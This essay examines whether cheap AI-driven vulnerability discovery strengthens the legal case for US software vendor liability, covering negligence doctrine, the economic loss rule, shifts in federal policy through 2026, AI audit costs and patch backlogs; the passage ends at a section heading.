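# Does cheap AI vulnerability discovery strengthen the case for software vendor liability?

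## Why US software vendors rarely pay for insecure code

Software vendor liability is a software supplier's legal responsibility for harm caused by flaws in its code, whether it sells, licenses or hosts the product. In the United States, that responsibility is slight. When criminals break into a company through a flaw in software it bought, the company and the people whose records are stolen usually absorb the loss. Legal scholars have called for reform for decades, and vendors have long answered that nobody can find every flaw in millions of lines of code. AI models that find security flaws quickly and cheaply have weakened that answer. How much that matters depends on why vendors escape liability today, and the difficulty of finding flaws is only a small part of the reason.

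### Bugs, vulnerabilities and the four elements of negligence

A bug is an error that makes software behave in a way nobody anticipated or wanted. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to steal, alter or block access to data or systems. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, illustrates the difference with a database that mishandles an odd input. The error is just a bug if it only shows an error message to the person who typed the input, but it is also a vulnerability if someone can craft the input to make the database reveal or erase its data. Some bugs become vulnerabilities only in certain configurations, or only after somebody invents a way to exploit them.

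Many vulnerabilities belong to a bug class, a recurring kind of flaw with a known cause and a known prevention. In SQL injection, a standard example, a website asks for a customer's name and pastes whatever the visitor types into a command written in SQL, the usual language for querying databases. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can get the database to run it. Programmers have long been able to prevent this simply by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Vendors still ship the flaw, and Dempsey (2025), in *The MAGA Case for Software Liability*, notes that it stood third on the nonprofit MITRE Corporation's list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses. Of the 25 weaknesses on the 2024 list, 21 had carried over from 2023.

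The usual model for making vendors pay is negligence, a legal wrong with four elements. Suppose a clinic's scheduling software has a SQL injection flaw. An attacker copies and erases the patient records, and the clinic closes for a week. To recover from the vendor, the clinic must show that the vendor owed it a duty of care. It must show a breach, meaning that the vendor fell below the standard of care, the precaution the law expects of a reasonable firm in its position. It must show causation, meaning that the attacker got in through this flaw rather than, for example, an employee's stolen password. Finally, it must show a loss of a kind that the law compensates.

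Cheap discovery mainly affects breach, the question of whether the vendor took reasonable care, because a vendor that could have found the flaw at little cost has a harder time arguing that it was reasonable not to look. But the plaintiff must first establish that the vendor owed a duty of care. Judges decide that as a question of law, whereas juries normally decide breach. Musser shows that the two main barriers to suing a software vendor are both rules about duty. A case that fails on duty ends before the court considers what the vendor could have found.

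### The economic loss rule and the license

In the US, the economic loss rule generally bars negligence claims for purely financial loss. Courts justify it differently depending on whether the parties have a contract. When the parties are strangers, judges fear unlimited liability, since one careless act could bankrupt a company if it had to pay for losses that spread through the economy. When the parties have a contract, judges want them to bargain over remedies in advance rather than ask a tort court to improve the deal later.

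The rule covers every industry, but it affects software especially strongly because most programs do not control anything that can physically injure a person. When they fail, they shut computers down or expose or delete data, and the resulting losses are financial. The clinic's lost week of income is typical. Suing under strict liability, which makes the maker of a defective product pay without proof of carelessness, would not help the clinic either, because US courts apply the economic loss rule to product claims as well. Musser calls the vendors' overall position near-immunity.

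The economic loss rule does not give vendors complete immunity, and it varies by state. In litigation over a data breach at the retailer Target, a federal court reviewed the rule in eleven states and concluded that in six of them it did not bar the claims on its face. There is also an exception for professional malpractice, which lets a client sue a careless professional over purely financial losses. Musser would extend that exception to software developers, but only customers in a contractual or nearly contractual relationship with the developer could recover.

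Even where the rule would allow a claim, the software license usually blocks or limits it. Vendors routinely disclaim implied warranties (guarantees of basic quality that sales law adds by default), disclaim liability in tort, or cap the damages a customer can claim. Courts routinely enforce these terms, even in take-it-or-leave-it forms that customers could not have negotiated. Jen Easterly, then director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), complained that consumers must wade through "seventeen pages of legalese", as Mitchell (2023) reported in *Easterly discusses efforts on software security*. A vendor that expressly promised security could face a claim for breach of contract, but very few vendors make such a promise.

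Where one barrier is weak, the other can still block a claim. The clinic's patients never agreed to the license, so its disclaimers are a poor defense against their claims. But the patients have no relationship with the vendor and their losses are mostly financial, and the economic loss rule is strongest in such cases.

Vendors face a greater risk of liability when their software causes physical injury. Musser cites claims over a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart, a computer chip that stalled a truck in an open intersection, and a baby monitor whose alarm failed before a child died. The plaintiffs in the baby-monitor case lost because their expert evidence was inadequate, but the court accepted that a better-supported claim could have gone forward. In all three cases, the software was part of a physical device that malfunctioned without being hacked.

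The other exception is public enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and in a 2015 case against the hotel company Wyndham, a federal appeals court accepted that at least some inadequate cybersecurity can count as unfair. A review of the agency's settlements suggests that it has required a fairly consistent set of minimum practices, which matters for later arguments about what "reasonable" means. But FTC enforcement is a weak substitute for liability because the actions are sporadic, the agency's authority over cybersecurity remains in doubt, and the penalties do not compensate victims.

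### Why the market does not fill the gap

Buyers also cannot punish careless vendors by shopping elsewhere, as the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson explained in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). They cannot tell secure software from insecure software, much as used-car buyers cannot tell a sound car from a bad one. They therefore will not pay extra for security, and a vendor that spends more on it cannot recover the expense. The software business also rewards whoever captures a market first, which encourages vendors to ship early and fix problems later.

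Anderson's other point was about who bears the loss, and his best example was cash machine fraud. When a bank disputed a customer's complaint, the burden of proof fell on the bank in the United States but on the customer in Britain, who found it almost impossible to meet. British banks grew careless and suffered more fraud than US banks, even though they spent more on security. Anderson also borrowed the observation that people will pay to keep viruses from damaging their own computer, but hardly anything to keep it from being hijacked to attack someone else's.

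The security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in *New National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) that he had advocated vendor liability "since at least 2003". He considers insecurity an externality, a cost that a business creates and other people pay. A vendor that skips security testing saves money, while its customers buy firewalls, clean up after break-ins and lose data. But Schneier wanted vendors to bear only part of the cost. In a 2004 essay, he divided responsibility among the vendor, the attacker, the author of the attack tool and the network owner, and objected that the network owner was paying for everything.

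The argument explains the problem well but gives weaker support for any particular remedy. A bank runs its own cash machines and holds the records, so making it pay puts the burden on the party with nearly all the control. A software vendor shares control with customers who choose the settings, delay updates and reuse passwords. Liability would still improve the vendor's incentives, but courts would have to decide whose carelessness caused the damage.

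### What Washington proposed

In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to draw up a cyber strategy, recommended a law that would make the companies that assemble finished software and hardware liable for incidents that exploited known, unpatched vulnerabilities. The Biden administration went further in its *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023). Like Anderson, it argued that markets "impose inadequate costs" on those who introduce vulnerable products and often reward them, and that vendors use their market position to disclaim liability by contract.

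The administration accepted that even the most advanced security program cannot prevent every vulnerability. It therefore sought to hold vendors liable when they "fail to take reasonable precautions", which is the language of negligence. It wanted legislation that would stop vendors with market power from fully disclaiming liability and would set higher standards of care for certain high-risk uses. A safe harbor, a rule shielding companies that follow specified practices, would protect vendors that develop and maintain their products securely. The administration would not have held open-source developers liable for components used in commercial products. It also said that the safe harbor must evolve to include new tools for vulnerability discovery, which left room for better tools to raise the standard.

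The proposal directly addressed the license barrier, but its discussion of liability does not mention the economic loss rule, which a statute would also have had to displace. Academic advocates of liability usually want Congress to curtail or abolish that rule for software. The law firm Pillsbury noted in *Biden Administration Proposes Cyber Strategy Shift* that the administration had published no legislative text and that passage through Congress was far from certain.

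Meanwhile, through its Secure by Design campaign, begun in 2023, CISA tried to persuade vendors to take responsibility for their customers' security instead of leaving customers to configure and patch products themselves. In May 2024 it introduced a voluntary pledge, whose signers agreed to work toward seven goals within a year, including a measurable reduction in at least one class of bug across their products. By that August, 200 companies had signed, according to ExecutiveGov (2024). The pledge is weak, however, because customers harmed by a vendor breaking it gain no right to compensation.

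Easterly wanted legislation as well as the pledge, and around August 2024 asked Congress for a liability regime with "an articulable standard of care" and a safe harbor. "We don't have a cybersecurity problem, we have a software quality problem," Easterly told the Black Hat security conference that month (Mitchell, 2024). Easterly had earlier complained that the industry's acceptance of "Patch Tuesday", Microsoft's monthly release of fixes, showed a willingness to live dangerously (Computing, *US announces far-reaching 5-point cybersecurity strategy*).

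### The objections

One of the oldest objections to vendor liability is that people blame the burglar for a burglary and do not look first to the maker of the locks or windows. *Personal Internet Security* records that a Microsoft witness made this argument to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in 2007. CISA director Jen Easterly argued in a September 2024 speech, excerpted in Slashdot's *CISA Boss*, that vendors build in the problems that "open the doors for villains to attack their victims". She wanted people to call these problems product defects instead of "vulnerabilities". Her argument is stronger for SQL injection, where the vendor has left out a standard safeguard, than for attacks by a state intelligence service.

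Musser, who favors reform, raises a version of the objection that is harder to answer. In 2017 Russian-backed hackers put the NotPetya malware into accounting software from a small Ukrainian company, Linkos Group. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that disabled computers around the world, with no attacker involved. Each incident caused roughly $10 billion in losses. Most current proposals attach liability only to vulnerabilities that someone exploits, so they would expose Linkos to lawsuits but would not cover CrowdStrike. Yet commentators largely agree that CrowdStrike cut corners and that Linkos could have done almost nothing. Courts are reluctant to hold a defendant liable for failing to stop a criminal from causing a harm if the defendant could carelessly cause the same harm without liability. This defect in the proposals is more a reason to broaden the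 duty, or to narrow the group of people who can sue, than to have no duty.

Industry also objects more broadly to regulation and its cost. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the business community's biggest cybersecurity request to the Trump administration was for fewer rules. Advocates answer that insecure software is already expensive and that the wrong people pay for it. Dempsey includes the government among them, since it is a large buyer that pays for the software and pays again when attackers exploit it. But Dempsey concedes that some repairs are too expensive for any reasonable budget. Google alone maintains hundreds of millions of lines of code in older programming languages that are prone to memory errors, and researchers at Google and Apple have concluded that rewriting all of that kind of code is impractical. The cost argument is therefore much stronger for old code than for a new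 product with a SQL injection flaw.

Another argument against liability is that it would hinder innovation. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the Black Hat conference in August 2026 that an overly prescriptive regime could be obsolete within 48 hours, according to CIO Dive (2026), which also described companies working closely with the administration to roll back Biden-era rules. Dempsey responds that the vendors failing to innovate are those that ship the same weaknesses year after year, and that present law protects them from competitors who have adopted better methods. Cairncross's warning also applies to a detailed checklist, whereas a duty to take reasonable care is not tied to any technology and so does not go out of date when the technology changes.

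That flexibility brings vagueness. Pillsbury expected the 2023 proposal to produce de facto security standards that courts would enforce, and a vendor might reasonably want to know those standards before it ships a product rather than after a trial. Dempsey would judge the product by a short list of features. A vendor selling to the government would attest that its software keeps user input out of database queries, has no default passwords, contains no vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, supports multi-factor authentication and can record evidence of an intrusion. The vendor would be liable if the product had one of these common weaknesses and a known technique would have eliminated it. This standard is clear, but it doesn't settle what care a vendor owes for flaws outside the list.

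### The reversal of 2025 and 2026

As of December 2026, Congress has enacted no software liability statute. The Biden administration's nearest substitute was a procurement policy that required companies selling software to the government to attest that they followed specified secure development practices. A false attestation could expose them to suit under the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government. *Software De-Simplified*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, traces the policy to the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which hackers reached federal agencies through a supplier's software. In January 2025, President Biden ordered suppliers to provide evidence as well as attestations. President Trump removed provisions of that order in June.

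On January 23, 2026, the White House budget office ended the mandate by rescinding the two memoranda behind it. Its director, Russell Vought, called their requirements "unproven and burdensome" and said they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. The new memorandum, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (M-26-05; Vought 2026), leaves each agency head responsible for the software on the agency's network. Agencies may still use the attestation form or ask vendors for a list of the components in their products. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* describes the result as a move from uniform requirements to separate policies at each agency.

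Vought and Dempsey both found the attestations weak. A year before Vought made them optional, Dempsey had complained that the form covered development processes and not the product, and that it required little more than "a good-faith effort" on some points. Dempsey wanted a stricter promise. Vought's change also affects plaintiffs arguing about the standard of care, because a practice that the government demands of all its suppliers is useful evidence of what reasonable vendors do. They can no longer point to a current requirement for these attestations.

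The national strategy changed six weeks later. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) mentions liability once, in a promise to "streamline cyber regulations to reduce compliance burdens, address liability," and align regulators with industry. It does not specify whose liability, or whether to increase or reduce it, though the surrounding words suggest less liability. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"*, found no discussion of increased liability for US companies, and Mayer Brown (2026) listed the shift of liability toward developers among the parts of the 2023 strategy that the administration had dropped. An action plan might have clarified the meaning, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) noted that the administration did not appear to have released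 one with the strategy.

AI brought liability back to Congress later in the year, but mostly for AI developers and operators rather than vendors of insecure software. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Neither report describes a new duty for vendors whose flawed products let attackers in. Another group of senators proposed a telecommunications security bill that would reduce liability. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC),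 a civil liberties group, argued that this is a bad time to ease pressure on large technology firms because AI systems are uncovering vulnerabilities at an alarming rate.

The administration has preferred coordination. Its Gold Eagle program brings together agencies, AI developers and critical infrastructure operators to confirm, disclose and repair vulnerabilities that AI finds. Participation is voluntary, and *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, lists the treatment of liability among the questions for companies considering joining. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had oversold the program but that it could help organizations decide what to patch first.

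*CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who led the campaign, continued their work outside government by starting the organization in November 2026. Former CISA director Jen Easterly repeated that the country has a software quality problem in *The End of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay for *Foreign Affairs*. According to OODA Loop's *Former CISA Director Jen Easterly on Securing Software at Scale*, the essay concludes that AI offers the only realistic path to systemic resilience. Briefly's *Ex-CISA chief says AI could mean the end of cybersecurity* reports that Easterly still blames vendors for putting speed and cost ahead of safety and grants that AI also helps attackers, but believes it could tip the balance toward defenders. For that to happen, AI has to make flaws cheaper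 to repair as well as to find.

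## What AI has made cheap, and what still costs money

So far, AI has cut the cost of finding vulnerabilities much more than the cost of fixing them. In July 2026, $25 of computing bought a search that would have taken a human specialist weeks. But somebody still has to confirm each flaw, repair it, check that the repair breaks nothing else, and get customers to install it. Most of that work remains slow.

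### How an AI audit works

Before language models, the main automated way to look for unknown flaws was fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of random inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing finds many flaws, but it covers some parts of a program much better than others, according to *The zero-days are numbered*, a 2026 post by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Expert researchers found the flaws that fuzzing missed, mainly by reading the source code and reasoning about it. Few people can do that, and it is slow.

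An AI audit automates the reading of code for flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does this. Researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and ask the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, identifies possible flaws, and runs the program to test them, repeating this as needed. It then reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with steps to reproduce it. For a large program, the model first ranks every file by how likely it is to contain a flaw, and many copies then work through different files in that order. A final copy reviews the reports and discards trivial ones. Some systems also draft a patch.

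Finding vulnerabilities with AI became practical once models could test their guesses. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes earlier attempts to have models such as GPT-4 analyze code without running it, which produced too many false alarms to use at scale. A model that has to produce a working test case can discard suspected bugs it cannot reproduce. This works especially well for memory errors, because existing tools detect them reliably. A bug that lets one user see another's private records doesn't cause a crash, so it is harder to confirm automatically.

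AI can find flaws that fuzzing misses. Researchers have fuzzed FFmpeg, a video-processing library, so heavily that they have written whole papers on how to do it. Anthropic's model still found a 16-year-old flaw there, though not a critical one, that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed. Ordinary video never comes close to the condition that triggers the flaw, but a careful reader of the code can see that the condition is possible.

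### What the searches cost

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, is a useful test because the organizers planted flaws and could count the misses. According to *SoK* (2026), an academic study of the contest, the systems had to find and patch vulnerabilities in real C and Java projects without human help. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code containing 63 planted flaws. Together they found 54 (86%, up from 37% at the semifinal a year earlier) and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11.

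DARPA gave the average cost as about $152 per task. According to its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a successful task could be proof of a flaw, a patch, an assessment of someone else's bug report, or a bundle of these, so $152 is not the price of a vulnerability. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws they found, although much of the money went on seven teams searching the same code. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the finalists later searched software in actual use and had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026.

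Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The oldest flaw the model had found was 27 years old and would let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic ran its audit of OpenBSD a thousand times for a total of less than $20,000, which also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues caution that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed. A vendor should therefore base its search budget on the $20,000 figure. It should also expect to pay people to check the results, and it could not assume that a thousand runs had found every flaw.

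Mozilla's results were more striking because Firefox already had a security team and years of fuzzing behind it. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had identified. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* suggested that many of the 271 were probably minor, since the official advisory credited only three entries to Claude. In May, Mozilla reported that it had rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating does not mean that an attacker could take over the browser with that flaw alone. Mozilla bases the rating on the symptoms of the crash and assumes that any such flaw might be exploitable, and Firefox has further layers of defense. Still, the ratings largely dispel the suspicion that the flaws were minor.

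Mozilla also reported that an elite human researcher could have found every one of these bugs. The model made more of that kind of expertise affordable.

### What any vendor can buy now

In April, few vendors could have repeated Mozilla's search. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) explained that Anthropic thought Mythos Preview too dangerous to release and restricted it to roughly 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services. Those partners' results that month are poor evidence of what a small software company could reasonably have done then.

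Weaker models, however, were already on general sale and good enough to be useful. Mozilla had found serious Firefox flaws with Opus 4.6 before it got access to Mythos Preview, and in May it advised anyone building software to start looking for flaws with a current model immediately. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its partner program, that many publicly available models could find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. Anthropic had also begun selling business customers a tool that scans their code and proposes fixes.

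By July the gap had narrowed further. Researchers used an off-the-shelf OpenAI model to find a serious flaw in the core of WordPress, the website-building software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* says the automated process took just over ten hours and cost about $25, while brokers reportedly pay up to $500,000 for such a flaw. Like Anthropic's $50, the $25 covers only the successful run, but any vendor could afford many runs at that price.

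The searcher no longer needs much skill either. In November, a reporter for the news site CyberScoop with no coding experience found a flaw in a WordPress plugin installed on more than 40,000 sites. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes six hours of work with two free AI models, one of which suggested what sort of plugin to examine. A third party validated the flaw within a day. It was a cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a logged-in administrator's browser into making unintended changes. The standard way to prevent this well-known type of bug is for the site to check for a token showing that the request came from the right page.

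Otto's experience is one anecdote, and nobody has counted the beginners who tried and found nothing. Otto could also choose the target and needed only one flaw, whereas a vendor has to search its entire product. But a vendor has programmers, knows its own code and can pay for better models. It would now struggle to argue that looking for bugs was too expensive, at least for the common types.

### Confirming, fixing and installing

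The first cost after discovery is checking whether the flaw is real. Until recently, Mozilla recalls, open-source projects knew AI-generated bug reports mostly as "unwanted slop", which was cheap to produce but slow and expensive to answer. Anthropic's results are much better. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of its open-source findings by November 2, 2026, and confirmed 94.2% of them, according to Anthropic's dashboard (2026). That rate makes the model look a little better than it is, because it includes duplicates and flaws that the project will not fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The model's severity ratings are less reliable. When reviewers checked 1,752 findings that it had rated high or critical, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated.

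Reviewers cannot keep up. By May 22, Mythos Preview had found an estimated 6,202 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic had reported 530 serious vulnerabilities to maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after those projects, and they had patched 75. The dashboard gave a figure of 97 patches for the same date, but that covered flaws of every severity, out of 1,596 reported, as quoted in Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The counts for all severities have since grown at every stage:

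| Open-source flaws, all severities | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. Part of the lag is normal, because Anthropic usually gives a project 90 days before publishing details, so many reports are recent, and some projects fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic concedes it is also adding to an overloaded system, and that some maintainers have asked it to slow down.

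The security company VulnCheck gave a harsher assessment, calculating that projects had fixed 202 of the 26,153 findings made by then, or 0.8%. That total includes every unchecked candidate, thousands of which no maintainer had heard about. The percentage is therefore a fair measure of Anthropic's backlog but a poor measure of how quickly developers fix flaws they know about.

Organizations with money can move faster, but they need a lot of people. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's repair effort. Faridi (2026), in *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses*, reported that the bank brought in roughly 1,000 contractors to join about 3,000 of its own technical staff on flaws that Mythos and other models had exposed. The bank's chief executive put the third-quarter bill at "a couple hundred million dollars plus". According to Neely (2026), in *Bank of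 America prices AI-exposed technical debt*, that sum also covers work on money-laundering controls, and the bank has not said how much it spent on AI-found flaws. Some of the flaws were in its vendors' software, so the bank was paying to deal with its suppliers' mistakes.

AI can write patches too, and the DARPA finalists submitted theirs in an average of 45 minutes. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, notes that research systems now produce plausible patches for more than 80% of the flaws in some benchmarks. "Plausible" means only that the patch stops the known test case and passes the program's existing tests, and benchmarks consist of flaws that somebody has already found and described. Sistany argues that most of the expense comes from working out what else a change might break, adapting it to every supported version, scheduling a release and waiting for customers to upgrade.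 Sistany admits that no published cost breakdown settles the point, but recent events fit the argument. According to Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, November outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and others suggested that rushed patches were themselves breaking systems.

Vendors working on their own code avoid some of these delays. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released its scanning tool, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to businesses repairing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. A vendor that catches a flaw before release saves even more time, because it doesn't have to repair older versions or get customers to install a patch.

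A patch protects only the customers who install it. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches studied how more than 13,000 organizations handled the vulnerabilities in a government catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Organizations fully remediated 26% of these vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before, CyberScoop reported. The median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43.

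These figures cover operators installing patches, not how quickly vendors write them, as Sistany explains. AI discovery did not cause the decline, because the data predate the surge, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) pointed out. The more likely cause is that organizations had more to patch. Qualys, a security company that worked on the report, counted 78% more instances of these flaws than in the previous year. AI has since added to the number of flaws to patch. The number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the 2025 total.

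### Do defenders come out ahead?

Anthropic expects cheap discovery to favor defenders eventually, though Carlini and colleagues accept that attackers may gain in the short term. They compare it to fuzzing, which helped attackers, as people had feared, but also became a standard part of defense. Mozilla is more confident. It wrote that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all. Attackers have had an advantage because they could spend months of expert labor finding one flaw that automated tools had missed, while defenders had to find every flaw. That advantage shrinks if machines can find whatever a human can.

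Researchers have long disputed whether flaws run out in practice. Sistany recalls security researcher Eric Rescorla's 2004 argument that if bugs are dense enough, removing one leaves the supply essentially unchanged. Some recent evidence supports Mozilla's view. Hendrix and Faler cite a November report that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs that the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked. One project's experience is limited evidence, though, and Mozilla warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand and produce new bugs as fast as AI finds old ones.

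Skeptics worry more about the years before the supply of flaws runs out. VulnCheck asks how many of the flaws in Anthropic's backlog attackers will find and exploit before Anthropic reports them. Publishing a patch is also risky because it shows attackers where to look. Attacks on the WordPress flaw found in July began ninety minutes after the patch came out, according to UT Austin's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*. In *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster*, Booth (2026) reported that researchers raced in October to patch an AI-discovered flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, while details leaked and attempted exploits surged. Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, took that month's incidents as a sign that AI had given attackers an edge. But in late October the security company Dataminr questioned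 whether the feared wave of breaches was arriving.

Defenders have the clearest advantage before a product ships. Outsiders generally cannot scan unreleased code, so the vendor can find and fix flaws first without alerting anyone. After release, attackers can search with similar tools, and every fix depends on customers installing it. Cheap discovery therefore makes it much easier to demand that vendors check new code than that they clear decades of old flaws at once.

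## Is it negligent to ship a bug that AI could have found?

The case for calling it negligent has four steps:

1. The vendor knows the bug class and how to prevent it.
2. AI can cheaply find instances of it in the vendor's code.
3. Repairing them costs less than the harm they threaten.
4. A vendor that ships them anyway is therefore careless.

This argument is convincing for a SQL injection flaw in a new product, but much less so for a subtle flaw in old code, which may cost more to fix than to find.

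### A known class can include difficult bugs

The security researcher Robert Graham argued that even path traversal, a seemingly simple type of bug, is hard to outlaw with a clear rule. In path traversal, a website lets visitors request a file by name, and an attacker adds "../", which means "go up one folder", until the request reaches private files. Robert Thau, who cited Graham in a reader's comment on Schneier's *On Software Liabilities*, explained that programmers can understand a defect without being able to detect every occurrence of it. Jeff Williams, who helped create a well-known list of web security flaws, said the same of every type of vulnerability. In a post quoted in Resilient Cyber's *Software*, Williams wrote that instances range from "completely obvious to insanely complex", and that only the obvious ones might justify liability.

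The objection is weaker for bug classes that a vendor can rule out without finding each instance. For example, the standard safeguard against SQL injection works even against attacks the programmer did not anticipate. Path traversal has no equally complete remedy, because some programs must open files that users name, and the right way to check a name varies by system. The vendor therefore has to search for mistakes. If AI can find complicated mistakes as well as obvious ones, the complexity of a flaw matters less than whether a reasonable search would have found it.

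Negligence law judges a vendor's search for bugs by what the vendor could have known and done at the time. A small company that shipped a product in 2024 was not careless just because a 2026 model can find the flaw. But most vendors keep releasing new versions, and they decide again what to check with each release.

Cheap discovery gives vendors a reason to look for vulnerabilities, but it does not require them to guarantee perfect code, because a vendor can search carefully and still miss something. Musser points out that all software contains an unknown number of undiscovered vulnerabilities, so the existence of one rarely proves fault.

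### Weighing the cost against the risk

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Under this test, a person must take a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. For software, B includes the cost of auditing the code, confirming and fixing bugs, and releasing the fixes. L includes losses to customers and the public as well as the vendor. Since no audit removes all risk, the cost of a precaution should be compared with only the expected loss it would avoid.

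A hypothetical vendor's product could suffer a breach costing $20 million. Auditing the product and fixing the bugs found would cut the yearly chance of that breach by 5 percentage points, reducing expected losses by $1 million a year.

| Precaution (invented figures) | Cost | Expected loss avoided | Owed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual audit, before any repairs | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | No |
| $20,000 AI audit and $300,000 of repairs | $320,000 | $1,000,000 | Yes |
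| $20,000 AI audit and $1.2 million of repairs | $1,220,000 | $1,000,000 | No |
| The same AI audit and repairs, once cheaper attacks raise the reduction to 10 points | $1,220,000 | $2,000,000 | Yes |

In this example, AI cuts the price of the audit by 99%, but the cost of repairs can still make the whole job too expensive. The last row shows that if AI also lets attackers find flaws cheaply, an unrepaired flaw is more dangerous, and the vendor owes repairs it did not owe before.

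Courts have previously considered the likelihood of crime when deciding what precautions were required. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), which Musser discusses, a landlord knew about assaults in a building's common areas but stopped employing a doorman. The court emphasized this knowledge in holding the landlord liable to a tenant who was later assaulted. Similarly, a vendor that knows attackers are using AI to search products like its own for vulnerabilities would find it harder to call an attack unforeseeable.

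If $100,000 of repairs would remove most of the risk, the vendor in the third row must still make them, even though it does not have to spend the full $1.2 million. The remaining flaws are harder to decide about. Sistany argues that companies tend to fix the cheap flaws first and put off those built into the design, such as a service that trusts another service when it should not. Those design flaws can be especially valuable to attackers, so the two amounts Hand compares, the cost of repair and the expected harm, can both be large.

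The formula helps identify which facts matter, even though nobody can say with confidence that an audit reduces the chance of a breach by exactly 5 percentage points, and juries do not usually do the arithmetic. For example, a plaintiff who proves only that an AI audit cost $20,000 has not shown what the repairs would have cost or how much safer they would have made the product.

### When the whole industry is behind

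A vendor might answer that its competitors do not run AI audits either. Hand rejected a similar defense in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off the East Coast. Neither had a working radio, so their crews missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Hand held these owners liable because an entire industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

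An AI audit is also a new and available device, but its results are harder to act on than a storm warning. The tug captain only had to head for harbor, while a vendor may have to check hundreds of reports and fix the confirmed bugs. Industry custom still counts as evidence, so as more vendors adopt AI audits, those that don't will look less careful.

Lawyers already expect plaintiffs to make this argument. In *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, Simon, Silverstein and colleagues (2026) predicted that plaintiffs might cite the availability of AI defenses as evidence of what is "reasonable". Wiley Rein's *Zero Day Factory* (2026) addressed vendors more directly, saying that widespread access to these tools could change the standard of care for software developers. Both firms advise companies on such risks, and neither cites a court ruling that a vendor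 was negligent for failing to use AI.

### Memory errors: prevent them or find them?

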